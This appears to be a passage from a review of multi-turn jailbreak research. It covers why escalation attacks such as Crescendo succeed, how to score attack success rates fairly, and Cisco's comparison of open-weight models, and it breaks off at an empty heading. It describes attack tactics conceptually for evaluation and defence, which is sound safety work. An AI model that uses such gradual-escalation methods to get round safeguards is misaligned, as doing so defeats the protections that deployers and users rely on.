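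The findings that the harm signal fades and that it grows could both be correct, because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the tokens of the model's reply, using classifiers trained on single-turn text. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* examined the end of the user's message, and its strongest results came from directions derived from multi-turn attacks. A conversation could move the model's internal state away from the pattern of a blunt harmful request and towards a different pattern that is just as recognisable to a detector trained to find it.

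The second study's results should also be read with caution. It suggests that later messages may simply be more explicit, in which case the signal grows because the request gets worse. The directions may also reflect the style of a particular attack, since the harmful goals appeared in attacks and the harmless ones in benign dialogues. The directions for different attacks, especially X-Teaming's, are only weakly similar to one another, which is consistent with this explanation.

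If the model does register the harm, the study suggests that it answers anyway because recognising harm and refusing are partly separate processes. This builds on Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can represent a single message as harmful and still comply. They confirmed the separation by changing the representations and observing what the model did. In the multi-turn attacks, the harm direction was only weakly aligned with a direction used as a stand-in for refusal. That direction is the difference between successful and failed attacks, which may reflect several things besides refusal. The multi-turn study also made no interventions, so it cannot show that a weak link between harm and refusal causes the attacks to succeed.

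A third measurement points to where the harm signal might come from. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) used GradSafe, a method that computes how a model's weights would have to change to make it reply "Sure" to a given input. Harmful requests produce a characteristic pattern of changes, and GradSafe scores new inputs by their resemblance to it. They scored only the user's messages and compared attacks with 2,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

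On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers got an AUC of 0.81 on the human-written attacks that Ha and colleagues also used when they scored each message separately and kept the highest score, but 0.74 when they scored all the user's messages together. They attribute the drop to dilution, in which the harmless messages obscure the one that gives the attack away. For 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the AUC was 0.50 for separate messages and 0.32 for all of them together, which means the combined score tended to rate the attackers' messages as less harmful than ordinary people's.

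This fits the bookseller's escalation, in which the assistant, not the user, brought up the doctor. If the user's side of a Crescendo conversation contains almost no sign of harm, the growing signal in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* probably depends on the model's replies, or on the combination of replies and requests. Dilution does not occur in every case. On Qwen2.5 7B, every scoring method performed close to chance on the human-written attacks, and scoring all the messages together worked best.

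Evidence from single-message jailbreaks is also mixed. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) analysed 26 types of jailbreak, excluding multi-turn attacks. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models tested, but those that lowered it more were not clearly more effective. The researchers also measured the internal shift that each type causes. Subtracting one type's shift often made the model refuse other types too, so the types seem to share a mechanism. The shifts remained similar even after the researchers removed the part related to harm, which suggests that jailbreaks do more than hide harm.

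*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts weakened five internal directions linked to refusal by 10 to 58%, so a model that complies may still carry much of the signal for refusing. These single-message results don't show what happens over a conversation, but they make it less likely that a single internal switch explains refusal.

### Training on blunt requests

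A common explanation for multi-turn failures is that refusal training consists mostly of single requests, so models never learn to refuse late in a conversation. The circuit-breaker results fit this explanation well, since the training examples were single-turn and the protection largely failed to carry over to multi-turn attacks.

Models usually still comply when the whole attack is condensed into one message, which is hard to explain if the number of turns is what's unfamiliar to them. A better version of the explanation is that training examples tend to state the harmful goal openly, so models learn to refuse open statements. Indirect requests would then be a problem in any format.

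Two small experiments support this version. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put a harmless question on a related topic, along with the model's answer, before an openly harmful request. An internal signal for refusal fired for 93.0% of the harmful requests alone and 89.5% with the extra turn, so the added context made little difference while the request stayed explicit. In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word experiment, the full build-up also hardly helped the attack if the last message named the word instead of calling it "it". Neither experiment is strong evidence alone, since the first added only one turn and the second covered a single task.

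The natural way to test this explanation is to train a model on indirect conversations, which might also make the model more resistant to these attacks. Even if it did, the explanation would remain somewhat uncertain, because extra training can help for more than one reason.

### Pressure to stay consistent

A model may also give way because it has already complied several times and continues the pattern, as Russinovich and colleagues' foot-in-the-door comparison suggests. This is plausible for a system trained to predict how text continues, because in most written conversations someone who has been helpful for five turns is helpful on the sixth.

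The evidence is weaker than the analogy suggests. If earlier compliance were the main cause, hiding the model's earlier replies should have had a large effect every time, but it did so only in some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversations. Ha and colleagues' condensed prompts contained no earlier replies, although the model answered the earlier questions before it reached the last one. The pasted conversations are not good evidence against consistency pressure, though, because pasted replies may create the same pressure as real ones if models tell speakers apart by style. A better test would be to rewrite the earlier replies as, say, an encyclopaedia entry, keeping the information but removing any sign that the model had been cooperating.

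*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from longer conversations. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play hundreds of characters and found an internal direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how far a model is from its usual helpful-assistant manner. They then tracked the models' positions on this axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

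That counts against a strong form of momentum, in which each step away makes the next one easier. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, because, as the researchers note, the earlier conversation shapes the latest message. The conversations were also ordinary chats about coding, writing, personal problems and AI, and nobody was trying to jailbreak the model.

Drift along the axis does seem to matter for role-play attacks. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a character and answer an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant's usual manner, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second message, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The model also gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two characters were about equally far from the assistant.

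Lu and colleagues also intervened on the models, which most of these studies did not do. They kept the models' internal states from moving too far along the axis, which cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without a measurable loss of ability. The same intervention helped in a simulated conversation with a distressed user, in which Llama 3.3 70B had drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. So losing the assistant persona causes some failures, but it is a less convincing explanation for an escalation like the bookseller's, in which the assistant talks about a book in its normal manner throughout.

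### Refusal in the first words of a reply

Another explanation is that models usually refuse at the start of a reply, and a model that has begun with "Sure" tends to continue. An attacker then only has to get the model past the first few words, and can do this at every turn by sending messages that each look harmless.

*HARC* (2026) places the decision even earlier, while the model is processing the prompt. It examined three single-message attacks: DAN, a role-play prompt; PAIR, in which an attacker model refines a prompt over repeated attempts; and CodeAttack, which disguises a request as computer code. DAN suppressed the model's internal refusal signal but left its harm signal intact, PAIR suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal remained active, and CodeAttack suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing its harmful reply, but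 too late to stop the reply.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' Crescendo conversations, the harm signal also seems to have stayed low during the reply. If that difference is real, it would help explain why circuit breakers stop many single-message attacks but few Crescendo attacks. Circuit breakers work only if the harm signal is high while the model is writing harmful text, which is the case with DAN and PAIR but perhaps not at the end of a long escalation. However, the two studies used different measurements, and nobody has yet compared the attacks side by side.

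This explanation also accounts better for when a refusal fails than for why. It doesn't identify what in the earlier turns makes the model start its last reply with "Sure", so it is incomplete without one of the other explanations.

### Long conversations

Models may also lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the evidence for this. Li and colleagues (2024) found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and suggested that the system prompt receives a shrinking share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Later studies found the same drift in several kinds of model.

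Length can't be the main reason that escalation works, because successful attacks are often short. The 149 successful Crescendo conversations in Sheta and colleagues' tests had a median of three user messages, and some had only one. A long conversation also doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, the models stayed close to their usual manner in coding and writing conversations, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

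Conversation length probably matters more for rules that exist only in the system prompt, such as the instruction not to reveal the ending of the novel. Unlike refusal training, a system prompt is only a few lines of text at the top of an input that grows with each message. A deployer who relies on such a rule should test it on the thirtieth message as well as the first.

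## Setting up a test and scoring it

Testing a model against these conversations requires choosing an attacker, the goals to try, the number of tries to allow and a judge for the replies. These choices can affect the score more than the model does. In one experiment, the same attack on the same model scored 92.5% with the attack's own judge and 23.3% when three judges had to agree.

### The attacker and the harms

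Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the threat model for a jailbreak test as

M = (s, 𝒟, C).

The test estimates α, the probability that an attack on a goal from 𝒟 succeeds under conditions C. 𝒟 is the range of harmful goals the tester cares about, and C is the set of conditions the attacker works under, such as access, time and tools. The success criterion s is 1 if the model's reply is one the tester wants to prevent and 0 otherwise. In practice, the tester approximates 𝒟 with a list of goals and s with a judge, and either approximation can be poor.

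Test conditions should match the decision the test will inform. A deployer should test the finished product as customers use it, through the chat window with the system prompt and filters in place. A developer considering publishing the weights should test the model without the system prompt or filters, and let the attacker control the conversation history, the settings and the start of each reply, as anyone with the weights could.

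Small differences in access can change the result. Cygnet is a closed model hardened against jailbreaks. When its safeguard triggers, the chat window ends the conversation, but API users can continue. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, human testers working for Scale AI got harmful replies on 169 of 240 goals before the safeguard triggered, and on another 17 afterwards. The attack success rate is therefore 70.4% for the chat window and 77.5% for the API.

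Many tests take their goals from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. Someone should read the goals first, whatever their source. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation and found requests for tips on using dating apps. Of the evaluation's ten prompts on political activity, they thought one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered, seven were borderline and two were fine. The evaluation had reported an ASR of over 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's policy.

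Breadth also matters, and it is *MultiBreak*'s main contribution. The dataset contains 10,389 scripted conversations covering 2,665 distinct goals in 26 categories. Scale AI's published collection has 537 conversations and 406 distinct goals. The RedQueen dataset has 56,000 conversations, but they are built from 40 templates and cover only 656 distinct goals. Across five target models, attack success rates (ASR) in *MultiBreak* ranged from about 60% in the most resistant categories to 79% or more in the least resistant, so a test's overall ASR depends on its mix of topics.

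MultiBreak fine-tuned three open-weight models to write attacks, ran the attacks on a group of target models and had automated judges score the replies. Conversations that succeeded often enough went into the collection and became training examples for the next round. If the targets or judges disagreed about a conversation, another model rewrote it, and the researchers discarded the rest.

This procedure makes the collection a hard test, but every conversation in it has already worked on some models, so a model's ASR on MultiBreak does not estimate how often attackers in general succeed. The scripts are easy to run repeatedly, which makes them useful for checking whether a new version of a model has got worse. However, a model that resists them may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

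### Human or automated attackers

Scale AI's 2024 study made the case for using human testers. Experienced testers attacked four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, through a chat window. Each tester had 30 minutes per goal, and up to three could try the same goal. The researchers compared the results with those of six automated single-turn attacks.

| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
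|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* summarises this as an ASR of over 70% against defences that reported single-digit ASRs under automated single-turn attacks. The study's figures support both parts of that claim for latent adversarial training and Cygnet, but the testers did less well against circuit breakers, and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks. Cygnet's 0% ASRs under automated attacks come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt.

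The gap has several possible causes. Unlike the automated attacks, the human attackers could use many turns and were limited by time rather than by a number of steps. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try with only one, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from skill and how much from the extra turns. The researchers also left out Crescendo, the obvious automated comparison, because its code was not yet public. The study did show that a defence could look very safe in the standard tests of the time and still fail against a patient human attacker using a chat interface.

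Human testers cost far more than programs, and they need to know the subject. The same testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to extract specialist biology from a model within 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit and stopped after 240 total hours of work. A low ASR from testers like these may reflect their lack of expertise more than the model's resistance to attack.

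Automated attackers are the practical choice for tests that have to be repeated, such as comparisons between models or versions. I expect human testers to be most valuable for finding tactics that the automated attacks lack, which can then be added to the next automated test.

### Five attacks under equal conditions

Published success rates for automated attacks are hard to compare because each attack usually comes with its own budget and judge. *MT-JailBench*, from May 2026, rebuilds five attacks from interchangeable parts and runs them on the same 159 HarmBench goals. The five are Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker (which can approach a goal through one "actor" after another).

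The researchers ran each attack with two budgets. The large one followed the attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The small one allowed ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They also scored the results in two ways, using either the attack's own judge or a rule that three judges must all agree. Two of the three judges give yes-or-no verdicts and the other uses a five-point scale. These are the results for GPT-4o:

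| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo goes from fourth place to first mainly because the other attacks' scores fell, for different reasons. Its own score rose from 74.2% to 79.3% on the smaller budget, a difference of eight goals that is probably due to chance.

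ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes when the budget shrank, because it relies on switching to a new actor when one fails. X-Teaming restarts with new strategies and Chain of Attack backtracks repeatedly, so they also succeeded less often. Crescendo follows a single strategy and adapts each message to the last reply, which takes fewer exchanges.

Foot-in-the-Door's score hardly changed with the budget but depended heavily on the judge. On Llama 3 70B it scored 92.5% with either budget, and 23.3% when all three judges had to agree on the large-budget results. Its own judge and Chain of Attack's were both lenient. The three-judge figure may somewhat understate the attack's success, because if an attack stops as soon as its own judge reports success, a lenient judge will end some conversations before they reach a reply that stricter judges would accept.

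No ranking of the attacks held for every target. With the small budget and three judges, Crescendo led on three of the four models, but X-Teaming beat it on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%. The number of complete runs can also affect the ranking. When the researchers compared the two attacks' ways of writing messages, Crescendo's method had most of its successes in the first few runs, while X-Teaming's caught up gradually.

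The researchers also swapped parts between attacks and found that the method of writing messages made the most difference. Combining Crescendo's method with X-Teaming's revision and control produced the highest ASR on 19 of 21 models. A tester who uses only one older attack may therefore underestimate what a slightly better one would achieve.

The turn limit still affects attack success on newer models. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) gave X-Teaming attacks that had failed in the first five turns another five, which raised the attack success rate from 13.8% to 22.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna and from 23.9% to 34.0% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

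### Retries and a fair baseline

If each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each try independently has a p = 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% in five tries and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% in ten. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is therefore more than six times as high with ten tries as with one, even though the model is equally vulnerable on each try.

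This formula converts a one-try ASR into a ten-try ASR only if every prompt has the same chance of success. Suppose 10 prompts out of 100 always work and the other 90 never do. The one-try ASR is again 10%, but it is still 10% after ten tries, because retrying doesn't help with the 90 prompts that never work. In general, the tester has to apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results. If tries are independent, that average can't exceed the figure for prompts that all have the same success rate, so a one-try ASR of 10% means a ten-try ASR of at most 65%.

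In *MultiBreak*, with GPT-4o mini as judge, conversations succeeded against a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model 26.6% of the time in one try. If all the conversations were equally likely to succeed, the formula would give 79% within five tries and 95% within ten, but the measured rates were 66.5% and 77.9%.

Two models with the same one-try ASR can differ in how well they resist retries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies from Llama 2 under 49 settings. The one-try ASR stayed near 20% under almost all of them, but the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random. The extra randomness made some prompts less likely to work, but it gave many that had always failed a small chance on each try, which adds up over 49 tries.

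Unequal retries can make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that compared an attack scored on the best of 392 replies with a rival scored on a single reply. The first had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, and the second had an ASR of 31%. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

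They also sent each of the 160 prompts with the questionable political examples to Llama 2 7B 50 times, unchanged and with highly random sampling. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The original evaluation had reported 31% for a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with around 50 tries. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two evaluations used different judges and some of the prompts were harmless. Still, most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over a plain request may have come from the retries.

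The same problem affects comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten chances to send a message and see the reply. A fair single-turn baseline should therefore allow ten separate messages and let the attacker revise each one after seeing the previous reply. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) does roughly this. It allows each multi-turn attack one conversation of up to five turns, and PAIR, the single-turn attack that refines its prompt, up to five queries to the target.

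It is hard to tell how much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results comes from the conversation unless both tests have the same budget. Chang and colleagues reported average success rates of 13% for single-turn attacks and 64% for multi-turn attacks. Applying the retry formula to the single-turn average gives a ceiling of 50% for five independent messages and 75% for ten. The real rate for repeated single messages would probably be lower, since some prompts would fail however many times they were sent, but measuring the difference requires running the test.

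### The judge

A tester has to define success before choosing a judge. For example, the bookseller's assistant might say that the murderer is either the doctor or the nephew, which is a partial answer, or confidently name the gardener, who is innocent. The Scale AI study did not count partial answers as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks automated judges against human labels, counts both partial compliance and harmful instructions that wouldn't work. That definition suits a test of whether the model refuses. A test of how much real help an attacker could get needs a stricter definition, and probably an expert to apply it.

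Even with a clear definition, judges make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

In their example, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is nevertheless 46% for system A and 60% for system B. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on A, but 90% and 30% on B:

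- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A tester who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would conclude that B is less safe. With both error rates, the tester can calculate the true attack success rate as α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For B, that is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5.

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. In a test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave one attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

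The results for *MultiBreak* also depend on the judge. On the small DeepSeek model, *MultiBreak*'s one-try ASR was 54 points higher than the next-best dataset's when judged by Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text, but only 3 points higher when judged by GPT-4o mini. Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of the DeepSeek model's replies, although Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies they considered harmless. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on only 13%, because it missed most of the harmful replies. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, reviewers agreed with GPT-4o mini on 89% of replies and with Llama Guard on 78%. Because a judge can work well on one target model and poorly on another, it needs to be checked on each.

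*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four widely used judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at separating harmful from harmless replies to single-turn attacks. This was a harder test than judging all replies, because the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. But these hard cases matter most for an attack success rate (ASR), because every reported success is a reply that some judge marked as harmful.

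Retries make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 18% of goals with ten tries per goal and 64% with fifty. An attack that uses the judge's scores to choose its next message can also drift towards harmless replies that the judge counts as successes, so a different judge should decide the final score.

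*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that are real. With a precision of 70%, a reported ASR of 60% becomes 42%. This correction is rough because it ignores any successes the judge missed. Collecting several apparent successes per goal makes it more likely that at least one is real. If the judge's errors are independent, that chance is 70% for a goal with one accepted reply and 97% for a goal with three.

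These corrections require human labels, so a tester should have people label a sample of replies for each model and each attack, including some that the judge rejected. The report should also give the exact judge model and its instructions, since *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both.

### What to count

A tester can calculate the ASR by reply, conversation or goal. In the earlier example of 10 goals tried 5 times each, the ASR was 24% by attempt and 60% by goal. If each attempt were a conversation with eight replies, and each of the 12 successes came in a single reply, the ASR by reply would be 3% (12 of 400).

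Counting messages is rarely useful for these attacks because most messages are only preparation. The rate per conversation shows how often an attack works, and the rate per goal shows what share of goals an attacker could eventually achieve. *MT-JailBench* counts goals, while Chang and colleagues count conversations. *MultiBreak* counts scripts, with about four per goal on average, so goals with more scripts have more influence on its ASR.

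The tester also has to decide which replies the judge sees. *SEMA* scores only the last reply, which limits judge errors but can miss a harmful answer in the middle of the conversation. For its automated check, the Scale AI study scored every reply and flagged the whole conversation if any one was harmful. This catches more harmful answers but gives the judge more chances to be wrong. With a 2% false positive rate per reply, an eight-turn conversation with no harmful replies has a 15% chance of being counted as a successful attack.

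Neither method works when the attacker has split the goal into harmless parts. The judge then needs the full conversation and the original goal to decide whether the answers together achieve it.

### Harmless control conversations

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Some defended models in the Scale AI study also failed on harmless questions. One tester reported that the circuit-breaker model could produce gibberish when asked a general question, such as what doctors do, as soon as its answer mentioned disease. Another wrote that the model with latent adversarial training sometimes declined harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one.

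Every test should therefore include, as controls, harmless conversations that resemble the attacks. In the publisher's case, a bookseller might ask about the novel's themes, its final chapters and the doctor's character, and then ask for a shop-window blurb that gives nothing away. This conversation has the same subject and length as an attack, but the assistant should help throughout. A control on an unrelated subject, such as opening hours, would be too easy.

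The share of harmless control conversations that the model refuses indicates how much its safeguards get in the way of ordinary users. Without this number, a tester can't tell whether a safeguard recognises attacks or blocks long conversations about sensitive subjects in general.

Controls are also an easy way to check the judge. Any harmless conversation it marks as a successful attack is a false positive. The false positive rate may be higher in real attacks, where a reply can discuss a harmful subject at length without giving useful help, so controls do not replace human labels.

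### Uncertainty

An ASR from a limited number of conversations is an estimate. The usual approximate 95% interval for a measured rate p from n conversations is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For an ASR of 64%, the results are:

- With 499 conversations: 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 499) = 0.042, or about 4 points either way.
- With 62 conversations: 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 62) = 0.119, or about 12 points either way.

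Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", which could mean 499 in total or 499 per model. A total of 499, shared evenly among eight models, would be about 62 each. But trying five strategies on each of 96 goals takes 480 conversations per model, so 499 may be the number for each one. The difference matters when comparing models. If one model scores 64% and another 54%, the 95% interval for the gap is about 6 points either way with 499 conversations per model. With 62, it is about 17 points either way, which is too wide to show that the models differ.

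The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if several pursue the same goal. In the extreme case, where all five conversations on each goal end the same way, 499 conversations contain only as much information as about 100, and the interval grows from 4 points to 9. Reporting the number of goals as well as conversations lets readers judge how serious this is.

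The simple formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. In the Scale AI study, one automated attack failed on all 240 goals against a model trained with latent adversarial training, and the formula gives an interval of zero width for that result. The study used the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates the interval from exact binomial probabilities. For 0 successes out of 240, it gives a range from 0 to about 1.5%.

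These intervals account only for chance variation. Judge errors, a poor choice of goals and a weak attacker can each change the result by much more than 4 points.

### What a report should disclose

- The exact model version, its settings and system prompt, and any guardrails in place.
- The attacker's access, and the attack method and attacker model, or the skills of the human testers.
- The source of the goals, how many there are, and the results by category.
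- The maximum number of turns, retries and restarts, and the budget of any single-turn baseline.
- The definition of success, the judge and its instructions, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack.
- Whether the ASR counts messages, conversations or goals, and which replies the judge saw.
- The refusal rate on harmless control conversations.
- The number of conversations per model, with an interval for each ASR.

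## What tests of open-weight and closed models have found

Cisco has tested eight open-weight models and 15 closed ones, each time with a set of single prompts and a set of conversations.

### Eight open-weight models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, published by Chang and colleagues in November 2025, tested one model from each of eight developers. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 prompts from Cisco's private collection, with no follow-up. The multi-turn test used the setup described earlier, with 96 harmful goals and five families of attack.

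| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.81 | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.32 | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.48 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.58 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.85 | 8.5 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.94 | 6.5 |
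| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.32 | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.53 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 13.11% | 64.21% | 51.10 | 4.9 |

Every model did worse in the multi-turn test, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from about 16 points on single prompts to 67 points in conversations. Apart from Gemma, the models that did badly in one test tended to do badly in the other. The correlation between the two columns is 0.61 for all eight models and 0.90 without Gemma, but eight models are too few for either figure to be reliable.

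Success rates depended far less on the attack family than on the model. Averaged over the eight models, they ranged from 61.7% for role-play to 65.7% for contextual ambiguity. Reframing after a refusal was the most successful family against Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma, and the least successful against Mistral Large-2, Llama and Qwen. This may be because reframing requires an initial refusal, and the second group rarely refused for long.

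Chang and colleagues say their results for gpt-oss-20b fit OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused 96 to 98% of the time. Their single-turn attack success rate roughly fits those tests, but their multi-turn rate is at least ten times what OpenAI's figures would suggest.

### How much of the increase comes from the conversation?

Chang and colleagues describe the multi-turn rates as 2 to 10 times the single-turn rates, but their own table gives 1.7 to 8.5 times. Cisco repeated the 2-to-10 range in 2026. The error is minor, but other problems make it hard to tell why the multi-turn rates were higher.

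The two tests used different prompts. The single-turn set included ready-made jailbreaks, such as 21 prompts per model that Cisco classes as "complex", while the multi-turn attacker started from 96 predefined goals. If those goals were easier to achieve, the multi-turn rates would be higher even if conversation made no difference. A cleaner comparison would use the same goals in both tests.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by 2025, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. This dual role made the assessment automatic but not objective, although Chang and colleagues say it did both. A weak attacker probably lowered the success rates, since a newer model would write more persuasive messages, while a weak judge could have raised or lowered them. Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and false negatives but don't estimate how common they were.

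The denominators of the multi-turn percentages are also unclear. The study's 499 conversations may be the total, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* reported, or the number for each model, but neither fits the results. If 499 were the total, there would be about 62 per model, but a rate of 92.78% requires at least 97 trials. If each model had 499, Llama's rate of 87.02% would be impossible, since 434 successes would be 86.97% and 435 would be 87.17%. The rates may count something smaller than a conversation, or each model may have completed a different number. Without the real denominators, readers can't calculate how precise the rates are.

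The rise from 13% to 64% doesn't show, on its own, that conversation weakens a model's refusals, because a longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. A conversation of 5 to 10 turns allows about seven tries. By the retry formula, seven independent tries at 13.11% would succeed at least once 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the multi-turn average.

In practice, repeating a request helps an attacker much less than this calculation suggests. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 current open-weight models as agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. It picked 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on every model. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, and 28.8% of requests worked at least once in five runs. If every request had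 been equally likely to succeed and the runs had been independent, that second figure would have been about 56%.

Arena repeated its requests word for word, and an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal would do better. So in a fair single-turn test with several tries, the eight models Cisco tested would probably have averaged well above 13% but below 64%. The conversation itself accounts for the difference between that unknown figure and 64%. Chang and colleagues list part of this test, sending the same single-turn prompts three or five times, among their suggestions for further work.

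### Gemma's low rate and developers' priorities

Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety, but the model's size explains it at least as well. Gemma-3-1B-IT has about 1 billion weights and is by far the smallest model in the study. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or write answers too poor for a judge to count as harmful. It also had the fourth-highest single-turn rate of the eight models, which would be surprising if its safety training were unusually careful.

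Google's larger and newer open-weight models have not stood out in the same way. *MT-JailBench*, the May 2026 study that rebuilt five attacks from interchangeable parts, also tested two versions of Gemma 4. The study's strongest attack succeeded on 79% of goals against the smaller version and 73% against the larger one.

In general, though, a model's size doesn't predict much about how easy it is to attack. In the same study, Crescendo succeeded on 58% of goals against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 69% against the 70-billion-parameter version, so the larger model was easier to attack. The larger model was harder to attack in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, where Crescendo succeeded on 65% of goals against Nano and 42% against the larger Super.

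Cisco links each model's results to its developer's priorities, which it infers from technical reports and public statements. Mistral and Meta leave much of the safety work to deployers, and the technical reports from Alibaba and DeepSeek did not discuss safety or security. The link is plausible, since these four developers' models had the four highest multi-turn rates. But the study has only one model per developer, so its results can't separate the effect of a developer's priorities from that of the model's size, age or training. Phi-4 also fits this explanation less well, because Microsoft documented steps to reduce malicious fine-tuning, yet the model's multi-turn rate was 8.5 times its single-turn rate, the largest ratio of the eight.

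Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. It ran the tests with a product from its AI Defense line, which it sells to companies that deploy models, and the study's stated aims include showing "the value of professional AI security solutions". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it does mean that independent replication would be valuable. Nobody outside Cisco can repeat the exact test because the prompts are private.

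Some outside evidence supports these broad findings. *MT-JailBench*, which uses public goals and published code, also found that a Mistral model was the easiest to attack. Its strongest attack succeeded on 82% of goals against a later DeepSeek model, close to Cisco's 80% for DeepSeek v3.1, although the two tests used different attacks, goals and judges.

### Fifteen closed models

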